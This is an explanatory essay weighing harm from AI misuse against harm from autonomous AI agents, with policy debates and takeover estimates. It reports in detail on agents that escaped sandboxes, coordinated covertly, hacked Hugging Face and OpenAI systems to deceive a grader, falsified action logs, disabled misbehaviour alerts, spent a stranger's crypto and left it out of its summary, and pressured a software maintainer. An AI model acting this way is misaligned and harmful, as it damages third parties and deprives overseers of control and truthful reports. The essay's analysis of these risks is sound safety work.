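Sexual images are the clearest exception. Detecting a fake does not undo the harm, so better detection is of limited use, and spam filters do not stop a girl's classmates from sharing fake images of her. Better defences make the images harder to produce in the first place. Bengio and colleagues report that removing sexual content from a model's training data is emerging as an effective way to do this. Governments can also act against apps built solely for abuse, which is a far narrower step than restricting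 general-purpose models.

### Thompson's objection and the reply

According to Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Derek Thompson thinks the more dangerous uses of AI justify "extraordinary" government action, including rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. He argues that every general-purpose technology brings new risks, but that some of AI's abilities surprise even its developers and that it could quickly become dangerous in many fields at once. He does not specify which restrictions he has in mind.

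Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it targets harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't rule out such measures, but think each of these features calls for stronger justification.

Their main objection is that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is difficult to obtain, yet limiting their spread still took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no comparable bottleneck. The basic techniques are public, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases, control access to closed models and perhaps limit where researchers could work. Every advance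 that made models cheaper to train would require stricter rules.

They also cite earlier attempts to restrict dual-use knowledge. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making information online. The final law applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and sought a way to read encrypted messages. Court rulings and executive action later reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. These cases show that governments can overreact, but they are selected examples. The uranium controls described in the same essay were expensive too, yet few people would want to have gone without them.

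Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience. When the first internet worms spread, software makers responded with safer browsers, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan propose helping schools, hospitals and small government agencies find their own weaknesses. They also want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attacker used AI.

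This is a strong answer to the problem of enforcement but a weaker one to the problem of unexpected dangers. Offline backups protect a hospital even against attacks nobody has foreseen, but most defences are designed for a particular danger. If a developer finds that its model has an unexpected ability, it needs time to warn the people at risk, and delaying the release is one of the few ways to get that time.

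Resilience also requires a competent government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States has done little to build resilience, because doing so takes legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. A president acting alone, by contrast, can restrict a company. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but until it improves, the alternative to restricting a model may be to do very little.

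### When does a delay help?

The two positions are closer than the argument over "extraordinary" measures suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary pre-release testing a mild intervention and accept that it could give defenders time to prepare. They object mainly to restrictions that are meant to last.

A delay helps most when defenders have a specific job they can finish in that time, as in the earlier example of 1,000 organisations. Several months may be enough for a few companies to repair programs that millions of people use, but not for thousands of hospitals and town councils to install the repairs.

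Anthropic is trying this approach with Project Glasswing, in which it studies the hacking abilities of its most capable model before making it widely available. In Anthropic's September 2026 report, the only misuse involving its Mythos-class or Fable models, which have stronger safeguards, was one case of illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). This is encouraging, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and attackers who did well enough with older models had little reason to try the newer ones. Kapoor and Narayanan consider Glasswing important but insufficient.

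Resilience alone is enough when attacks are frequent and each causes a limited loss, because defenders can learn from each one. Banks and email providers have dealt with fraud this way for decades, though victims have lost considerable sums. Delaying new models by a few months would change little, since criminals can already write persuasive messages with the models they have.

Biological weapons are the hardest case for both sides. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which gives defenders physical points at which to stop him and favours resilience. But society might not survive enough failures to learn from them as banks learn from fraud. If a model gave attackers real help, restricting it would be easy to justify while governments closed the gaps in DNA screening. But if that took five years and an open-weight model offered the same help after one, the restriction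 would cover only the first year.

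## How much harm comes from AI systems acting on their own?

Unlike misuse, autonomous AI behaviour can do harm without anyone intending it. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the servers of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Their developer, OpenAI, was only trying to measure how well its models could hack. Anthropic, Google and Meta have admitted to similar but smaller incidents. The confirmed damage is modest, and much of the debate is about whether it will stay that way.

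### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no internet access, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test without all the safeguards on its public products to find out what the models could do.

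Two METR researchers and Redwood Research's chief scientist later spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, many of them with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30 to 40% of its programs, the specified flaw doesn't help an agent get the flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

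The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with each other. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in an internal service that supplied software to the agents, and it asked for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and built shared tools. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others.

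They had also worked out, within hours, how to calculate the flags without using the specified flaws. Submitting those flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader did not include.

This search led them to Hugging Face, which they thought might hold records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day agents found flaws in the company's systems and began running commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those active on the message board as the attack grew. Many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down. Hugging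 Face locked out the rest the next day.

Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO", then went ahead. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

On 13 July, agents turned to OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI discovered them only that day, after a security alert.

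### What the agents took

OpenAI confirms in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested links to ExploitGym or a related test.

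Much of the cost therefore probably came from the clean-up. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside investigators. Its own analysis stalled at first because the commercial AI models it tried refused to process the attackers' commands. Still, the agents had access that a criminal could have used to do much more harm.

### Why did they do it?

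Wijk and colleagues at METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI and Hugging Face's investigators put more weight on attempts to look up solutions. The accounts are compatible if the agents' aim changed over time. METR's explanation fits the later days better, because by then most agents on the message board already had their flags.

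On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test. Some also tried to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts show agents trying this out on a small scale. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the stated purpose was always to deceive the automated grader, not people.

The investigation is much better evidence of what the agents did than of their motives or what they were willing to do. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not question. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run the other 5% of the agents, to analyse them. It made errors that they took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed that the investigation would not cover whether the agents would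 have done something worse in other circumstances.

### The warnings and the response

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, when some training tasks depended on files they could not reach. Late that month, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent doing this. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which agents were doing the same, but the team on call let the test continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service they were using. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to delete the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers leading the response had not understood what the messages meant.

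OpenAI has since begun requiring automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, whenever a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools in training or tests. OpenAI says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. The company also added training tasks that reward agents for stopping when a task is broken and teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

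OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. When it published its account on 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run. In September it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

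### Other companies, other targets

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. The testers had given the models a fictional scenario and told them to break into another machine to retrieve a flag. Anthropic revealed a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and hacked another company. In September, after questions from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

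These cases are connected. The startup Irregular was running the tests for Google and Meta, and its spokesperson said that Meta's incident involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had already disclosed. If testers tell a model to break into a fictional company and accidentally leave it able to reach real ones, much of the blame belongs to the set-up. But in the attack on Hugging Face, the OpenAI agents left their task to attack a company that had no part in it.

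On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate data on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident, which became public only in late September.

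The UK's AI Security Institute had similar trouble in its own tests. Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, according to Cross (2026, *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*). With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 14%.

Anthropic described one of the institute's tests in October. Its model Mythos 5 had to break into a simulated network, and when its first attempts failed, it tried to get malware into a real software project on the developer platform GitHub. It invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic found it very difficult to get the model to stop once the attack had begun, even after telling it that the developers were real. The company says its newer models are less likely to do this.

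### Incidents outside hacking tests

Some of the later disclosures involve much more ordinary work than hacking tests, where attacking a company is at least the kind of thing the agent was built to do. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of the four incidents as critical, but found and disclosed them only months later. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* gives details of all four, three of which appear in the table below with a case from Anthropic.

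| Model | Work it was doing | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family | Updating a cryptocurrency trading prototype | Paid fees from a stranger's wallet | Spent test tokens with no market value |
| OpenAI model | Looking for public information | Entered and changed an organisation's internal system | Downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data |
| OpenAI internal model | A task that led it to hospital data | Got round a block on a government website | Downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds |
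| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | Inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages | Sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder | Marked as spam and never forwarded |

In the wallet case, the model checked 362 wallets before choosing one. Its written reasoning shows that it questioned whether it could use the funds. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* explains that the model decided the owner had effectively abandoned them.

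Several more attempts failed or did little damage. OpenAI found that its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways, but found no evidence of a breach. The research organisation Transluce found signs of failed attacks on an American education office and on Canada's national archives, though it could not confidently trace the Canadian attempt to OpenAI.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outsiders also discovered roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company said it had considered the incident similar to others it had already shared.

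### How many incidents have there been?

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had published 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators about more than 80. These incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. These totals can't all measure the same thing. A blocked attempt to open a web page and the theft of a database could each count as an incident, so the totals are a poor measure of harm.

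Inc. Russia reports that California alleges OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems. The state says that some of these cases involved employees' personal data and that most had not become public. If this is true, the published cases may leave out some of the more harmful ones.

None of these accounts mentions a death or injury, or reports evidence that an agent was trying to seize power. The clearest evidence against such an aim comes from the Hugging Face attack, where the agents' stated reasons concerned the grader. But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. People who worry about AI takeover have long predicted that systems with ordinary goals would seek resources in this way, and the agents ended up with administrator access without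 needing to want power for its own sake.

### Test results and everyday errors

Experiments can reveal a dangerous tendency without harming anyone outside the laboratory, and such results belong in forecasts of harm but not in counts of past harm. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI, reported that advanced models sometimes behaved deceptively in tests. The OECD's incident monitor classed one article about this research as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm (*OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models*, 2025).

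Some of the misbehaviour in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* also matters mostly for what it suggests about the model, such as the more than 100 test solutions in which METR found that a model had cheated. The list also includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of these happened during real use. But 21 of them come from Anthropic's own reports on three of its models, and the other three come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may simply publish more than other companies, so this does not show that its models behave worse.

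It also means that everyday errors are almost invisible. If an agent deletes a customer's folder or pays an invoice twice, the case gets onto a list like METR's only if somebody writes it up in enough detail. These errors could easily add up to more harm than the famous incidents, because so many more people now delegate work to agents. A list made up mainly of developers' disclosures can't show whether they do.

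### A failure of alignment or of security?

Most people who work on AI safety see the incidents as a failure of alignment, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. On this view, the problem is what the agents were trying to do, and it will get worse as they become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

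OpenAI's own data provide the best support for this reading. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and OpenAI says the training then reinforced this behaviour. Severe cases of unauthorised communication also increased during training. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's explanation, quoted by Financiarul, is that a grader that fails to notice cheating rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat next time. Stronger sandboxes do not remove a tendency that training has already produced.

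Most security specialists, by contrast, blame the companies. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Bonta takes the same view in his lawsuit. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he told the press that stories about rogue AI were a distraction from a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

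The missed warnings make the charge of negligence hard to dismiss. OpenAI already had monitors that would have caught the agents, but had not switched them on for these tests. Basic precautions might still not have kept the agents in the sandbox. OpenAI had tested it, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software. Better monitoring would have shortened the incident, but probably would not have prevented it entirely.

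Both failures contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. It would not have happened if the agents had stopped at an impossible task, or if OpenAI had watched them properly. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If alignment is the main problem, better agents will keep finding ways past whatever controls a company adds, but if the main problem is security, companies that take it seriously can keep up.

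The evidence since July is mixed. Anthropic says its newer models are less destructive, which suggests that destructive behaviour need not increase with capability. But OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour, even though the model was better at completing tasks. In October, OpenAI also disclosed that agents had weakened an internal system for detecting misbehaviour, and said it had no satisfying explanation yet (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*).

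California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox on 20 September, after the company had tightened its security. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until people intervened. The alleged escape suggests that security barriers alone won't be enough, but the two-hour delay was a failure of the company's procedures.

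### Narayanan and Kapoor's middle position

In their September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor try to combine the two readings. They agree with the security specialists that OpenAI failed to take adequate precautions, and argue that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. But they don't think companies can simply apply old security methods to AI agents. They consider AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a system from outside, an unsolved problem that will get harder as agents improve.

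They would therefore put additional money into control before alignment. They call for research into controlling more capable agents, for tools that put existing research into practice, and for changes inside companies to make sure staff use those tools. They see standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to slow the most reckless development.

Liability is the most attractive part of this proposal because nobody has to settle the dispute about causes first. A company that has to pay for the damage has a reason to fix its training and its sandboxes. But the California lawsuit shows how weak the financial incentive could be. The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation by both, the total would be at most $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could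 count violations differently. California also wants an order forcing OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would matter far more than the penalties.

The preference for control over alignment is more debatable. Control would have helped most in July, but OpenAI's monitors work well partly because agents write down what they are doing. If agents learned to leave out the incriminating parts, companies would need either new forms of control or agents that would not try to break the rules in the first place. Narayanan and Kapoor take this danger seriously, and it is a good reason not to neglect alignment.

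They also admit that in their original essay they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. But they think the incidents support their prediction that dangerous behaviour will show up before it does serious harm, because the agents were still bad at hiding what they had done when the public learned about them.

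That is true of the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim detected itself. It is less true of the cases that OpenAI found months later or that outsiders found first, and late discovery makes such cases less useful as early warnings. In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI research company Goodfire access to its internal systems. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons.

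### What does this mean for ordinary users?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in unusual conditions. OpenAI had asked them to hack, given many of them impossible tasks, let some run for days and removed many of the usual safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100.

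This is reassuring about the product, but it is OpenAI's own result on one test, and a low rate can still matter at scale. Suppose a model compromises a system in one of every ten such runs without safeguards, and in one of every 1,000 with them. A company that ran 10,000 would still expect ten cases. (Few ordinary jobs resemble an impossible hacking task, so the real number should be much lower.)

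The best figures on real work come from before July. AiNews reported that OpenAI had used an AI monitor to review tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents. The most common kinds of misbehaviour, such as bypassing restrictions, each affected less than 1% of traffic, and the monitor found no scheming or sabotage. But even 0.1% of ten million sessions is 10,000, and the figures depend on what the monitor could recognise.

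The test setting may also exaggerate the danger because the agents in July focused intensely on a grader, which an accountant's software agent would not have. But developers train models with graders, and the habits may carry over. The model that used a stranger's wallet was doing a programming job and lacked test tokens, a problem any programmer might run into. It left the spending out of its final summary, so a customer who read only the summary would not have known about it.

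## Which of the two is the larger source of harm?

Misuse has caused far more recorded damage so far than autonomous AI behaviour. Americans reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025, whereas the main harm from the best-known autonomous incident, the attack on Hugging Face, was an expensive clean-up. Autonomous incidents may be growing faster, though. The people who fear AI most worry about a catastrophe that has not happened, so past damage cannot show how likely it is. The ranking also depends on how one classifies each case.

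### Sorting harm by who meant it

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that the usual division into misuse and accidents leaves out structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation so that even competent, well-meaning people make dangerous choices. They define misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, and accidents as harms from systems that behave in ways nobody intended. Their historical example of structural risk is the European railway system before the First World War, which ran as designed and which nobody misused. Its interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a war, though historians disagree about this.

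Some apparent accidents also look different from this perspective. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a person, and commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared it would be oversensitive and make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

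Nobody intended the death, so it counts as autonomous harm, but the company's choices did more to cause it than any fault in the software. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places this kind of negligence between accident and misuse. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind points out that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. For example, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

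Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify only events that kill all or almost all of humanity. They sort these by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, or an AI system. A scenario that fits several of these categories goes into the first that applies, and AI comes last, so a catastrophe counts as the AI's doing only if no human meant to kill.

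They also borrow a rule from the law of murder, under which unintended victims of an intentional killing still count as murdered. Under a similar rule, all of the harm would count as misuse in the earlier case of the shopkeeper whose attack on a competitor's website also took down a dialysis clinic's booking system.

One of their own scenarios shows how much such rules matter. Two hostile states let AI systems run the drones on their borders and write their "red lines" into the software. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack without waiting for an order. The software overreacts, and each attack sets off a larger one. Leaders who want to stop fear looking weak, and the war spreads until almost everyone is dead.

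Critch and Tsimerman class this as intentional killing by states. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme, it is mostly structural, because rivalry pushed both governments to automate. One could also call it autonomous harm, since it involves loss of control and neither government wanted billions of deaths. A single event of this size would outweigh every other case in the comparison, and which total it counted toward would depend on a rule about collateral damage.

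### What incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One could compare misuse and autonomous behaviour by counting the cases in which somebody meant harm and those in which nobody did, but the result would depend on what journalists find worth reporting.

This can badly distort the comparison. Suppose misuse and accidents each cause 1,000 incidents a year, and journalists cover 5% of the misuse but only 1% of the accidents. The database would then contain 50 cases of misuse and 10 accidents, and misuse would look five times as common as accidents.

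It is unclear whether incident databases overstate or understate the share of harm caused by autonomous AI. Ordinary fraud is too common to be news, while an AI agent that hacks a company makes headlines around the world, which would inflate the autonomous share. But developers often learn of their agents' misbehaviour before anyone else does and can withhold it, as California alleges OpenAI did with most of its loss-of-control incidents. Counting database entries also reveals little about severity, since a stolen family photograph and a stolen national identity register can each count once.

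The MIT AI Risk Repository doesn't show which source does more harm, because it collects risks described in published papers and reports, not events. It labels each risk by whether a person or an AI system causes it, and whether they do so on purpose. A tally of these labels measures what researchers write about, so a danger that ten papers discuss can appear ten times even if it has never hurt anyone.

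Incidents are more useful for showing how harm happens. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* concludes from them that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, and describes many cases that involved single-purpose systems. Any statement about past harm therefore depends on whether older, narrower systems count. If they do, autonomous harm includes at least one death, in the Uber crash, and may include the harm to patients whose sepsis Epic's tool missed. Neither case is much help in predicting what a frontier model will do.

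For chatbots and agents, misuse probably still does far more harm than autonomous behaviour. Besides causing the fraud losses, it has harmed many people through fake nudes. The published agent incidents are far fewer and mostly involve computer systems and data.

Ordinary errors could still close much of the gap. If ten million people each lost $100 worth of work a year to mistakes by AI agents, the total would be $1 billion, more than the losses reported to the FBI. Few of them would report it. These figures are invented but not absurdly high, and they show that misuse leads partly because fraud victims have somewhere to report their losses.

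### Which is growing faster?

Both trends are hard to measure. The FBI only began counting AI-related complaints separately in 2025, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. Anthropic rates the hacking accounts it bans as more dangerous than before, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

Disclosures of autonomous incidents went from rare to frequent during 2026. Some of this increase came from companies reviewing old test records after the attack on Hugging Face. But agents are certainly doing more work too. At OpenAI's research organisation, the amount of work done by agents more than tripled relative to human work between the start of June and mid-August. If agents had caused incidents at a constant rate per day of work, the number of incidents would also have tripled.

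Autonomous harm therefore seems to be growing faster than harm from misuse, but from a much lower base. This is weak evidence about which will be larger in ten years because rapid early growth, as with the adoption of a new technology, can level off at a high or low level. Where autonomous harm levels off depends on how well companies learn to control their agents.

### A risk that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor made their best-known argument about the worst case in the 2025 essay, where they called catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed. They used "speculative" in a specific sense.

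Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected only what they did not yet know about the asteroid's course, and more measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because it mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and further observation is unlikely to reduce it to zero.

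Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in this category because it rests on assumptions that may be false. In the standard thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. For that to happen, someone must have given great power to a system that takes instructions absurdly literally, and the system must have passed every earlier test. In a more worrying version, the system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, and better AI also helps them detect deception.

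The distinction is useful, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it appears to, because a risk that may be zero may also be large. Astronomers responded to asteroid 2024 YR4 by observing it more closely, years before the possible impact. Nobody can observe a future AI system before it is built, so we may find out late how dangerous it is. The AI Futures Project rejects treating "speculative" risks as a separate, low-priority category.

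The same label would fit some kinds of misuse. For example, AI may not make a biological attack any more likely, and researchers are trying to find out with laboratory trials. Narayanan and Kapoor treat bioterrorism as a real danger, but no more an AI risk than an internet risk. They avoid the problem by not weighing AI's contribution separately.

"AI as Normal Technology" ranks systemic risks above both misuse and misalignment. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks such as inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press are far more important than catastrophic ones. Most of these systemic risks come from people and organisations pursuing their own interests, often legally. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would probably call many of them structural.

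### What Narayanan and Kapoor revised

The 2025 essay also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings. The attack on Hugging Face, in which agents did real damage while pursuing a test result, is evidence against that prediction.

In September 2026, writing for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor revised parts of their position. They admitted that they had neglected dangers during development, and they now consider attacks by AI agents on computer systems an urgent risk, because agents can carry them out without human help. In 2025 they thought that automated tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders. They now find it plausible but not certain that better agents will upset that balance.

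They still reject the assumption that a rogue agent is catastrophic by default. They argue that people who assume this imagine an endless list of things such an agent might do, and that it would be better to name each danger and build defences against it. The dangers they name include hacking, biological attacks and military AI.

Evidence now shows that AI agents sometimes break rules and attack strangers' systems while pursuing a goal more single-mindedly than anyone intended, which makes that part of the concern about misalignment much less speculative. It is still speculative whether such agents could gain enough power to cause a catastrophe, and whether they would try.

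### Christiano's coin flip

Paul Christiano thinks they may. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three lectures in Toronto that November, speaking only for himself, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

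Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. Anyone trying to stop them, even the American president, would be as powerless as one person against the US military. He thinks it is reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon afterwards.

His most quoted estimate is that the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as quickly and in the easiest way they could. He expects the real chance to be lower because developers will not go that fast, but still calls the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies. He also says that any number is a subjective opinion, because he has no quantitative model and there are no comparable past events.

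Part of his argument is that training, by rewarding high scores, produces models that seek them and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

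The other part concerns speed. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his example of a benchmark of freelance jobs that each take a person about ten hours. AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40%. He also thinks AI advanced more in mathematics during October 2026 than in the previous decade. If AI research goes the same way, each improvement could speed up the next. He now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he has little confidence in the underlying data. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years, and by then there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything.

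Benchmarks show that AI systems are improving quickly, but the evidence about their motives is weaker. An agent that pursues a score has some reason to stop people from correcting it, and controlling those people would make the score more secure. These two steps are most of the difference between a break-in and a seizure of power. The agents of July 2026 had many days and a good deal of access, but in the records that investigators read, they tried to deceive the grader and took neither step.

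Outsiders also cannot check some of Christiano's evidence. He said three METR researchers had spent weeks looking at private data inside Anthropic and had reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish their results.

Christiano largely agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happened in 2026, but they disagree about how much warning there will be before serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect small failures to leave time for companies and governments to respond. Christiano thinks recent events are roughly what one would expect to see shortly before something very bad, and that there is already meaningful risk within six to 12 months. This part of the dispute about harm is mostly about how fast AI will improve, since that largely determines whether there will be enough time to respond.

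### Dangerous tools and dangerous people

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal takes nearly the opposite view from Christiano's. Its authors have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims in environmental politics, and they admit they have no special expertise in AI. They think the danger comes from governments, criminals and other groups misusing powerful tools, which can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

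They consider the concept of misalignment incoherent. People call a model misaligned when it follows instructions, such as a request to make a biological weapon, and also when it ignores them, such as by hacking a website to find an answer. The concept also seems to assume a single human will for the model to follow, but people disagree even about killing. Most would want a model never to kill anyone, yet armies are building autonomous weapons.

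This is a fair criticism of how loosely people use the word, but writers can fix the problem by saying whose intention they mean. A model that helps a terrorist, for example, does what its user intended but not what its developer intended. The objection also doesn't affect the category of autonomous harm, because people who disagree about human values can still see that OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face.

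The essay's factual argument, which is more important, is that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, and that every high-profile incident involved models being tested under conditions meant to push them to their limits. Aircraft makers likewise push prototypes until something fails, and nobody concludes from this that airliners are unsafe.

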